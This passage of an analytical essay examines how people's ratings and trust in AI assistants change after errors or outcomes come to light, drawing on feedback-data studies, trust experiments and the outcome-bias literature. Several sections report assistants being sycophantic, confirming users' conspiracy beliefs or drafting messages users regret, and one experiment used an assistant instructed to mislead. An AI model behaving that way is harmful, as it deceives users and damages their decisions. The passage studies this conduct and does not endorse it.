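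Students in this experiment gave their ratings after the whole session, when they already knew which answers were wrong, and did not re-rate any answer. Amaro and colleagues have earlier scores for only 17 of the students who saw errors, those who had used ChatGPT before. Their median satisfaction fell from 9 to 7. Their median trust fell from 5 to 4.5, which could have been chance. These students based their earlier scores on their previous experience with ChatGPT and gave the later ones after the experiment, so they were not judging the same thing both times.

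Survey responses also suggest that reactions to errors vary widely. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that false answers had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known that models invent facts until the survey showed them an example. Other participants said that their trust in an answer depended on the stakes. People who already expect occasional mistakes have less reason to change their opinion of an assistant after seeing one, though they may still think badly of the answer.

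*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reports an experiment in which 294 participants received several rounds of financial advice. For some of them, the advice in the second round contained an inaccuracy, which they generally recognised. Their trust, satisfaction and intention to rely on the adviser fell compared with those of participants whose advice stayed accurate, with the largest effect on trust. The comparison group shows what happens to ratings over repeated rounds without an error. But each round brought new advice, so a lower satisfaction score in the second round may be a first judgment of a worse answer, and it doesn't show that anyone had revised their opinion of the earlier one.

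Trust does not always decline as errors accumulate. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study with 21 patient cases, in which most participants were nurses. Trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly steady over another. Even before receiving feedback on a case, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones. When raters know the field, their first rating already reflects some of what they would learn from feedback, so they have less to correct in the second.

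*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's expectations of an AI assistant move when they learn whether one answer was right. The 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten questions for each. It was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. After every question, participants saw its answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right.

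The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In this setting it gives

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, and n measures how firmly the person held the original estimate, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose that someone starts at 70% with a firmness of 4, and the first answer is wrong. The rule lowers the estimate by 0.70/5, or 14 percentage points, to 56%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at 63%. Biswas and colleagues worked out each person's firmness by asking in advance what they would believe after a right or a wrong answer, so people were moving less than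 their own forecasts implied.

Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it tended to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the assistant's accuracy on grammar was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pictures. When users rate their trust in the assistant again after learning that an answer was wrong, the new rating can therefore reflect earlier, unrelated experiences as well as that answer.

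Most of these studies lack a comparison group that has the same conversations without learning the truth. Jones and colleagues included one in their third experiment by randomly choosing who would see the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant was right in the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently. Among people who had seen the correct answers, the assistant with the bad record changed participants' minds 21% of the time and the one with the good record 67%. Among people who had not seen them, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

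Seeing the correct answers made people less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong, but it also made an assistant with a good record more persuasive when it finally gave a wrong answer. In the first experiment, an assistant with four disclosed errors still changed participants' answers 61% of the time on the last question, which they had been unsure of.

Participants in that experiment could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not why. Afterwards, people who had encountered the assistant with the bad record thought it was about equally likely that it had incorrect information (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The second explanation was correct. An answer key can show users that an answer was false, but they may also need the kind of information that Smith and colleagues disclosed to decide how much to blame the assistant.

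## Do users of deployed assistants withdraw approval when consequences arrive?

In the shopping experiment, the researchers told every buyer whether the product had the required feature, but ordinary users of an assistant learn of a mistake only if events expose it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of them.

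### How the researchers sorted the conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether users approve of conversations that could mislead them or take over their decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

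- *Reality distortion potential* is the risk that the user will come away with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms that a neighbour is spying through the television.
- *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when users hand over moral judgments, for example by asking the assistant whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when users hand over personal decisions, for example by having the assistant write messages to a partner and sending them unchanged.

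On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus gave the same grade as a human 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time.

A grade of moderate or severe means only that a conversation could do harm. In those conversations, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, with different instructions for each of the three types of distortion. A distorted action counted only if the user reported doing something because of the assistant and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the act did not reflect their own judgment. A distorted value judgment counted only if the user adopted a value from the assistant and later disowned it. A distorted belief counted, even without regret, if the user said that a false belief had taken hold or grown firmer, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes, or reported acting on it.

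| What the conversation could distort | Approval when there was a risk | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Average approval was near 80%, so approval of the risky conversations can have been at most about 20 points higher. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code. Sharma and colleagues argue that approval should have been lower if users noticed these risks and disliked them.

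Timing may explain part of the higher approval. The monthly share of thumbs up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Even if risky conversations were rated no higher than others from the same month, they could have exceeded the overall average by up to four percentage points, because more of them came from months with high ratings. Comparing conversations within each month would show how large this effect is.

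The low approval rate for distorted value judgments should be read with particular caution because it is probably based on very few conversations. The researchers found no true examples while developing that part of the classifier, and it detected none in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Signs of distorted actions were also rare, appearing in about 1 in 5,500 conversations in that sample.

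### Users who never find out

Users with distorted beliefs kept approving of the assistant, even though some had already suffered because of those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance by intelligence agencies. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble, but most still held the belief.

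A user can suffer a bad consequence without learning that the answer was wrong. Suppose that Claude agrees with a man that his colleagues are plotting against him. He confronts them, and they begin to avoid him. He can take this as further proof of the plot and think even better of Claude's answer. The passage of time alone gives him no reason to change his mind. To lower his rating for the right reason, he would have to learn that his accusation was false and that his colleagues were avoiding him because he made it.

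A message to a former partner is easier to judge because the reply may come within the hour and the user knows who wrote the message. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

This contrast fits the idea that approval falls only when people discover the problem, but the way the classifier sorted conversations exaggerates the contrast. It counted grateful statements as signs of a distorted belief, and grateful users are more likely to click thumbs up. The approval rate for these conversations would probably have been lower if the classifier had also found users who adopted a false belief without saying so.

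### One rating per conversation

The study compares single ratings of different conversations, so it doesn't measure whether users changed their rating of any conversation. Anthropic's summary of the study says the pattern "reversed" when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which could wrongly suggest that users first approved of a conversation and then changed their minds.

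Regret was one of the signs used to sort the conversations, so part of the lower approval comes from the sorting itself. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 people send a message drafted by Claude. At first, 800 of them like the draft and 200 have doubts. Later, 40 of the 800 and 80 of the 200 tell Claude that they regret sending it. Of those 120 people, only 40, or 33%, liked the draft at first, compared with 80% of all senders. This gap appears even though nobody changed their opinion of the draft, because people who had doubts were more likely to report regret.

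It is also unclear what the users were rating. They clicked a button on a particular reply, but the classifier read the conversation leading up to it. A user who came back to complain about a disastrous message may have been rating Claude's apology rather than the message.

The people who click are not typical either. Anthropic points out that users are more likely to give feedback on conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Many of those who regret following advice will never return to the conversation to say so, and if they clicked thumbs up at the time, their approval still counts in favour of the risky conversations. The high approval of those conversations may therefore include a good deal of uninformed approval, but we can't tell how much from a single click.

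### Three weeks without a reveal

Users might become more critical of an assistant if they kept using it as their lives went on. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, without knowing which version they had. A fourth group had no assistant. The researchers chose topics that involved a possibly unwise step, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

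After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant rated it as more helpful than people with the other versions did. They also felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice. These advantages lasted all three weeks. Their sense that the assistant understood them grew faster than in the neutral group, even though the assistant remembered nothing from earlier conversations. About 84% of participants with an assistant completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the versions, so disappointed users dropping out probably doesn't explain why the ratings stayed high.

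The neutral version adds a comparison missing from the study by Cheng and colleagues, which compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones. Participants also rated supportive replies above neutral ones, so a dislike of criticism can't fully explain the high ratings.

The experiment had no step that revealed the truth or the outcome, and participants rated only new conversations. Someone who ended a friendship in the first week and regretted it in the third could not go back and lower the first score. People with such regrets might have rated later conversations more harshly, but if so, they were too few, or their reactions too mild, to close the gap between the assistants. Three weeks may also be too short for the results of a bad decision to become clear.

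Even a full reveal might not remove all of this approval, because users seem to give some of it for sympathy rather than advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but similarly for practical advice and new perspectives. In another, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to continue with. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

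Repeated use may also make people more willing to ask an assistant for advice, even if the advice isn't good. By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. In *Tailored to you* (2026), after a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert.

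Ratings can also fall when people have learned nothing about the quality of the answers. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an assistant every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the assistant to be more or less eager for a personal relationship. In the first session, participants rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell for the eager versions and rose for the distant ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage. The novelty of the eager versions had probably worn off, though their falling scores alone could suggest that users had discovered a fault.

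### Asking again two days later

People often act on an assistant's advice, so there are plenty of consequences to ask about. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks after the conversation. They also asked about participants' well-being, which had not improved. A survey like this could easily include a second rating of the original advice.

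Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that asks users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rate their conversations a second time. Eight people used it in their everyday work and studies during a two-week trial. It captured 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| What participants rated (1 to 5) | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean rating shift | p-value |
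|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The average moved against the assistant on every measure. But five independent tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.045 by chance about one time in five. The changes also seem to come from very few people. If 29 clarity ratings from 29 different people had fallen and none had risen, the p-value would be tiny. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives the reported 0.068 when only four values change, all in the same direction. They probably compared each participant's averages, which would mean that all the falls in clarity came from about four people.

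Users in this study had not always learned the truth or the outcome before they gave a second rating. An email triggered the second rating if it was on the same topic as the earlier conversation and shared enough words with it. Such an email may mean that the user had acted on the answer, or it may be a coincidence. Some second ratings could therefore reflect what users discovered, while others reflect two days of forgetting or a change of mood. The trial had no comparison group that rated again after the same delay without a related event.

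The interviews show more clearly what people had learned. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy. A colleague replied that the policy no longer existed, and the participant confirmed this from another source and lowered the rating. The repeal was already knowable when ChatGPT answered, so the high first rating was uninformed approval and the lower one was a justified revision. Another participant raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers on the subject.

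A third participant said that being asked repeatedly had made them notice how readily the assistant affirmed everything, and they became warier of its praise. This may be a sensible reaction, but it means that asking people to reconsider can change their ratings even if nothing has happened since their first rating.

BITE is a separate research tool that runs alongside the assistants. Sharma and colleagues suggest studying whether assistants themselves could check in with users from time to time. If a check-in showed users the old conversation and asked them to rate it again, the company would learn whether those who had clicked thumbs up still approved.

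## How far should a rating move once the outcome is known?

If a company asked users to re-rate their old conversations, some would lower their scores because they had discovered a fault in the advice, and others because they had followed good advice and been unlucky. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how far a fair user's score should move. Baron and Hershey start from the principle that information learned only after a decision has no direct bearing on its quality, because nobody could have used it in making the decision. But an outcome can matter indirectly, as evidence of what an adviser knew or how reliable the adviser is.

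### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey divide the relevant information into three classes. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knows at the time of the decision. *Judge information* is what only the evaluator knows, which usually includes how things turned out. *Joint information* is what both know. When a user rates an assistant's advice, the assistant is the actor and the user is the judge. In the shopping experiment, the product table was actor information, and the customer's need for an 8K television was joint information.

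An outcome is useful to a judge who doesn't know everything the actor knew. Baron and Hershey discuss a study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about another nurse's mistake, such as leaving a bed railing down. The readers thought a bad outcome had been more likely when the patient fell out of bed than when no harm followed. This may have been hindsight bias, but the fall was also some evidence that the nurse had ignored a warning sign. A patient who falls is more likely to have been restless, and the nurse at the bedside could have noticed that.

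A judge who already has all the actor's information can't use the outcome to learn more about what the actor knew. In the bypass case, both the physician and the judge know that 8% of patients die from the operation. The patient's death doesn't show that the physician knew anything more, so the judge's opinion of the decision should stay the same.

When a reveal shows the rater a fact that only the assistant could see, it turns actor information into joint information. The whole fall in the rating can then be justified, as with the misdescribed television. A customer who learns only that the television lacks 8K, without seeing the product table, has slightly weaker evidence against the chatbot, because the table might have been wrong.

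An answer key shows whether an answer was correct, but not whether it was well supported. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a small museum is open on Mondays, as the museum's website lists. The museum has just changed its hours, and the user finds the door locked. The user has good reason to lower the answer's quality score, since assistants sometimes invent such details. If the user then sees that the website still lists the old hours, they should restore most of those points.

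Suppose the assistant had guessed, and the museum happened to be open. The user may reasonably think a little better of the answer, because checking is more likely than guessing to produce a correct answer. The higher score is fair given what the user knows, although the answer did not deserve it. The score should fall if the user learns that the assistant had no source.

Outcomes that depend partly on chance are usually weaker evidence of an answer's quality. If a fare rises after the assistant advised waiting to book, the traveller might wonder whether the assistant overlooked a strike that had already been announced. That suspicion justifies a small drop in the score, and the traveller can check it against the news from the day of the advice.

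### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how large the drop should be. Suppose that a user thinks there is a 70% chance that some advice is sound. Sound advice of this kind succeeds 80% of the time, and unsound advice 40% of the time. Out of 100 such pieces of advice, 70 are sound and 14 of those fail, while 30 are unsound and 18 of those fail. So 14 of the 32 failures follow sound advice. In symbols:

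P(sound | failure) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

P(sound | success) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82

To turn these probabilities into ratings, suppose that sound advice deserves 4.5 points and unsound advice 2. A user who doesn't know which kind they received should give the average, weighted by probability. Before the outcome is known, that is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.75. After a failure it is about 3.09, and after a success about 4.06. The rating should therefore fall by about 0.66 after a failure or rise by about 0.31 after a success.

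If the user instead drops the rating from 3.75 to 2.5 after a failure, it falls about 0.6 points too far. A rating of 2.5 would be fair only if the chance that the advice was sound had dropped to 20%. That would require failure to be about nine times as likely after unsound advice as after sound advice, but in this example it is only three times as likely.

How far a rating should move depends heavily on how much luck affects the outcome. The next table keeps the starting rating at 3.75 and varies the success rates, which are again invented.

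| Type of advice | Success rate if sound | Success rate if unsound | Fair rating after failure | Fair rating after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A share tip, mostly luck | 55% | 50% | 3.69 | 3.80 |
| The example above | 80% | 40% | 3.09 | 4.06 |
| A plain fact, little luck | 99% | 40% | 2.09 | 4.13 |

Lowering a rating by one point after a failure would be far too much for the share tip, somewhat too much for the middle case, and too little for the plain fact. So a wrong factual answer can justify a steep drop, but a bad investment result seldom does.

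People can move too little as well as too much. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, studied how people judge whether an auditor was negligent when they know that the audit ended badly. Knowing this should usually make people judge the auditor more harshly, so the researchers asked whether they went too far. They compared how far each person moved with how far a Bayesian with the same prior beliefs would have moved.

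People were too harsh when the Bayesian probability of negligence was fairly low and too lenient when it was fairly high. Peecher and Piercey call the second error "reverse outcome bias". They had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, in which people choosing under risk give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In *Judging Auditor Negligence*, Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007) put the change from too harsh to too lenient at a probability of about 40%.

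In the worked example, the advice has a 56% chance of being unsound after a failure. If people judge assistants as they judge auditors, they might lower their rating by less than the justified 0.66 points. Telling them to ignore the outcome would then make the error worse. Grenier and colleagues found this problem with most earlier methods for reducing people's reliance on outcomes, which made people less harsh below the crossover but even more lenient above it. Their new method reduced both errors, provided people used it early in forming their judgment.

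### When the user has seen all the evidence

Baron and Hershey hold that a judge who has all the relevant information should ignore the outcome. The philosopher Hedden gives reasons to doubt this in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, and argues that what psychologists call hindsight bias is often rational.

One of Hedden's reasons is that judges rarely have all the evidence. Jurors may have to decide whether a railway company should have foreseen a derailment. They receive briefing documents, but a long-serving employee has made many observations that no briefing can convey. The derailment is some evidence of what those observations were.

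The other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence. People can be unsure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and the outcome can help them decide. Hedden imagines an analyst who has data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One way gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%, so the analyst settles on 50%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the analyst should lean towards the first calculation, even though the original data haven't changed.

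Users can often see the text an assistant relied on but struggle to judge whether the assistant read it correctly. Suppose an assistant quotes a clause from a rental contract and says it lets the tenant leave with a month's notice. The tenant has the whole contract but finds the wording difficult. If a court later rules for the landlord, the tenant has good reason to suspect that the assistant misread the clause, even though both had the same text.

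Hedden's argument has much less force in the bypass case, where the description gives the risk as a number. The judge still has to decide whether relief from pain and five more years of life are worth an 8% risk of death, but one patient's death isn't enough to decide that. As Baron and Hershey point out, we can't learn from an outcome how much the decision maker values each possible result. A judge might doubt that the true risk was 8%, but Baron and Hershey consider the resulting judgment biased unless the judge has a good reason for the doubt.

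One objection to Hedden is that a perfectly rational person would already know how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. Hedden replies with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A perfect reasoner proves a theorem, then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle logical mistakes in 99% of people. She should have some doubt about her proof, even if it is flawless. Hedden adds that even if perfect rationality rules out such doubts, learning from outcomes is still the right response for people who fall short of it. This second reply is enough for judging users' ratings.

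Hedden accepts that people can shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The argument therefore supports some change in the rating, but not every drop.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* makes the related argument that people who are unsure what they once thought, and who trust their own judgment, should take an event as a sign that they had partly expected it. In a re-rating study, researchers can check what users remember thinking against their immediate ratings. If a user gave some advice 5 points but later says they never trusted it, the rating shows that they approved at the time, though it can't rule out a doubt they kept to themselves.

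### Why fair ratings should not fall on average

A fall in one rating doesn't show that the user was too generous at first. The user in the worked example judged as well as possible and still had to drop 0.66 points after a failure. But falls and rises should balance over many pieces of advice. Failures make up 32% of cases and successes 68%, so the average shift is

0.32 × (−0.66) + 0.68 × (+0.31) ≈ 0

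Denain and Steinhardt explain the general rule with weather forecasts in *Beliefs Across Time*. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday every Monday, and lowers it to 20% every Tuesday. The two forecasts can't both be well calibrated, because it can't rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays. But a forecaster could say 50% every Monday, then 60% on half of the Tuesdays and 40% on the other half, and be well calibrated on both days. The forecast may change each week, but the average change has to be zero. If the forecaster expected Tuesday's news to raise the forecast on average, Monday's forecast should already have been higher. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

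The same reasoning applies to ratings. Let R₁ be the immediate rating, R₂ the hindsight rating, and I everything the user knows when giving the first one. If the first rating is a calibrated expectation of the second, then

R₁ = E[R₂ | I]

where E stands for the expected value. Averaging both sides over all users and answers gives E[R₁] = E[R₂], so the average rating shift, E[R₂ − R₁], is zero. If the average is clearly negative, users probably rated the answers too highly at the start. Researchers can apply this test without deciding which individual falls were fair.

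In the shopping experiment, customers lowered their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback by an average of 1.09 after learning the outcome, which suggests that they had overrated it. Ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot rose by an average of 0.02, so there is no sign that its customers had overrated it.

These readings depend on three conditions. The researchers must ask the same question both times, which Liang and colleagues did not quite do.

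The outcomes must also be a representative sample. If researchers heard only from users whose plans had failed, the average shift in the worked example would be −0.66, even though the first ratings were perfectly calibrated. Including users who learn nothing, such as the shop's non-buyers, pulls the average towards zero and can hide overrating.

Finally, ratings must not drift by themselves, which researchers can check with a no-reveal control.

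Even when these conditions hold, outcome bias can produce a negative average by making the second ratings too harsh. Suppose that users in the worked example lower their scores by twice as much as they should after a failure, but adjust them correctly after a success. The average shift is then about −0.21, which looks like overrating even though their first ratings were exactly right. If they doubled both shifts, the average would be zero, and the test for overrating would not detect the bias.

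A zero average can also hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the rule can support many tests, because a rational person's expected change is zero whatever their earlier beliefs were. So the average shift in ratings should be zero within any group of answers that users could have picked out when they first rated them. Suppose that ratings fell by 0.8 for answers that agreed with the user and rose by 0.8 for an equal number that disagreed. The overall average would be zero, even though users had at first overrated the answers that agreed with them and underrated the rest.

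Researchers can't apply the rule separately to true and false answers, because users didn't know which were which when they first rated them. Ratings of false answers should fall when users learn the truth, even if those users rated carefully. A small average fall is also unsurprising among answers first rated 5 out of 5, because their ratings can't rise and some users will have rounded up from, say, 4.6.

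### Is it reasonable to judge advice by its results?

Most users will never do these calculations. They may just think less of advice that turns out badly, and whether that is sensible depends on what other information they have.

Baron and Hershey accept the rule for someone who knows only the outcome. They point out that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. The rule is most useful when the adviser knows much more than the judge, and especially when the adviser may want to deceive. The shop's chatbot could persuade customers that the television had an 8K screen, but its writing couldn't change the screen's actual resolution.

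Baron and Hershey object to using the rule where it doesn't fit, for instance when the judge already knows the odds. They suggest people may learn to apply it rigidly from seeing others punished for reasonable decisions that went wrong. They think the habit is usually fairly harmless, but less so when a malpractice verdict or an election depends on the judgment.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether earlier studies of the rule had found a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, reports that Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that those studies had not. Lipshitz replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary version is the mistake of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened too. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without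 first settling whether doing so is a bias.

A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad, since good decisions can also end badly. But if unsound advice fails more often than sound advice, then by Bayes' rule a failure makes it more likely that the advice was unsound. The mistake is to conclude from this alone that the advice was probably unsound. Had the user in the worked example started out 90% sure that the advice was sound, they should still have been 75% sure after a failure. So a study that shows only that ratings fall after bad results hasn't shown that anyone was biased. The second part of Lipshitz's reply is also fair, because a company that uses ratings needs to know how people respond to outcomes, whether or not they respond rationally.

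Another defence of the rule is that it keeps advisers honest. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?* describes research by Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini in which one person chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of another. The recipient tended to blame the chooser for the lottery's outcome, even when the chooser had taken the safe payment and had no control over the draw.

The researchers suggest that participants were carrying over a habit from ordinary life. If an adviser passes up a risky venture that then pays well, the venture may have been more promising than it looked, and perhaps the adviser didn't investigate it properly. The researchers draw the "dismal lesson" that, to ensure good behaviour, we may sometimes have to hold people responsible for events they can't control.

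Baron and Hershey make a similar allowance for punishment. It is often hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm can be a clue to their negligence. Even when we do know, punishing according to harm may set a clearer precedent for others. These are reasons to punish an adviser according to harm, but they don't show that a particular piece of advice was bad. If a user gives sound advice 1 point to discourage future carelessness, anyone who reads that score as a judgment of the advice will be misled. Discouraging carelessness is also a reason for a low score only if the rating can affect how the adviser behaves later.

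### Satisfaction may follow luck

If users are rating how satisfied they are with what happened, it is reasonable for luck to affect the rating, because they are judging events rather than the reasoning behind the advice. A patient's family, for example, can reasonably be devastated by the result of an operation that they still consider the right choice.

Liang and colleagues argue that in many settings an assistant's value to a user depends on the real consequences of using its answers and isn't a property of the answers themselves. Satisfaction measured after the outcome is a suitable measure of that value, since good and bad luck tend to cancel over many users. But it is a poor measure of whether a particular answer was well reasoned.

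A satisfaction rating can also move much further than a quality rating without any bias. Suppose the user in the worked example will be fully satisfied (5 points) after a success and thoroughly dissatisfied (1 point) after a failure. A calibrated first rating of expected satisfaction is 0.68 × 5 + 0.32 × 1 = 3.72. It should then fall by 2.72 points after a failure or rise by 1.28 after a success, while the quality rating should fall by 0.66 or rise by 0.31.

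These shifts should also average zero, so the test for overrating works for satisfaction too. But here a negative average suggests that users expected things to go better than they did, which can happen even when the advice was the best available. For example, a patient may hear that an operation carries an 8% risk of death, agree to it for good reasons, and still go into hospital quite certain of coming home.

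## How strongly do outcomes sway people who already know everything relevant?

Researchers can test for outcome bias by telling people everything the decision maker knew, varying only the result, and checking whether judgments of the decision change. Baron and Hershey ran five such experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In all five, the students judged decisions more favourably after good results than after bad ones.

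### Medical decisions with two endings

In the first experiment, 20 students rated a list of medical decisions that included the bypass operation with its 8% risk of death. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Seven decisions appeared twice, once with a success and once with a failure, with the two versions as far apart in the list as possible. On average, students rated the successes 0.70 points higher than the matching failures. The decision to perform the bypass scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

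Students gave both endings the same rating in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%. Many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which would have narrowed the gap between the ratings of the two endings.

Students also favoured successes, by 0.48 points, in the surgical cases where the patient made the decision. So the effect may not come only from students suspecting that the physician knew something the description left out.

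Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, though they had still favoured successes, and one was unsure. Four of the eight were also convinced that the result had not influenced them, but they had rated successes higher by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a user who sincerely promises to ignore the result may not manage it.

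### Gambles and forecasts

A reader of a medical story may doubt that the risk was exactly 8%, so for the third experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated the decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such gambles the gap averaged 9.9 points, or about 17% of the scale's length, compared with 12% in the first experiment.

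Students were also swayed by what would have happened if the other option had been chosen. When the man took the safe $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. The gap averaged 5 points across the four gambles. An assistant's sound, cautious advice could lose points in the same way. For example, a user who followed advice to keep their savings in the bank may rate it lower after reading that share prices have doubled, even though they lost no money.

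Participants may have misunderstood the question, because in everyday speech a "bad decision" can simply mean one that ended badly. So in the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey also asked 29 students to forecast the physician's future competence as a decision maker, from 0 (the least competent physician in the country) to 100 (the most competent). They explained that other staff performed the operation and that the physician had known nothing relevant beyond what the students were told. They also excluded the forecasts of anyone who thought the result should count.

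The remaining students still forecast slightly higher competence after good results, by 3.4 points, though the two forecasts were identical in 62% of the pairs. The gap in the ratings of the decisions themselves was also small, at about 5% of the scale. The stricter instructions and the exclusion of people who openly judged by results may have helped keep these effects small.

Some of those people explained themselves, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a skill that would carry over to the next patient.

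### The same person before and after two card draws

In the fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey questioned each person before and after the results, which makes it the closest of the five to a re-rating study. The 111 participants were students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined being paired with another student, who would choose between gambles for both of them. Each gamble would win both of them $20 or nothing. After two such choices, the participant could make the next two or leave them to the other student.

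Participants first answered eight yes-or-no questions about how willing they were to leave those later choices to the other student. In the first question, the experimenter would pay them $5 to do so. The payment then fell in steps to zero, and in the last three questions the participant would have to pay $1, $3 or $5. The first score was the number of yes answers. Someone who would hand over the choices for $1 but not for free scored 4.

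Then they learned what the other student had done. Each choice was between two decks of cards, and a red card won the $20. The ordinary deck held 26 red cards and 26 black, while the *mystery deck* held an unknown mixture. The student drew once from each deck, and each card went back after the draw. Baron and Hershey varied which deck came first and whether the student won both draws or lost both. Participants then answered the eight questions again.

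| What participants learned | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Of the 111 participants, 67 did not change their score. Most of the others changed it in the direction of the results. After two wins, 18 people became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. Answering the same questions twice can't explain the difference between wins and losses, because everyone did so.

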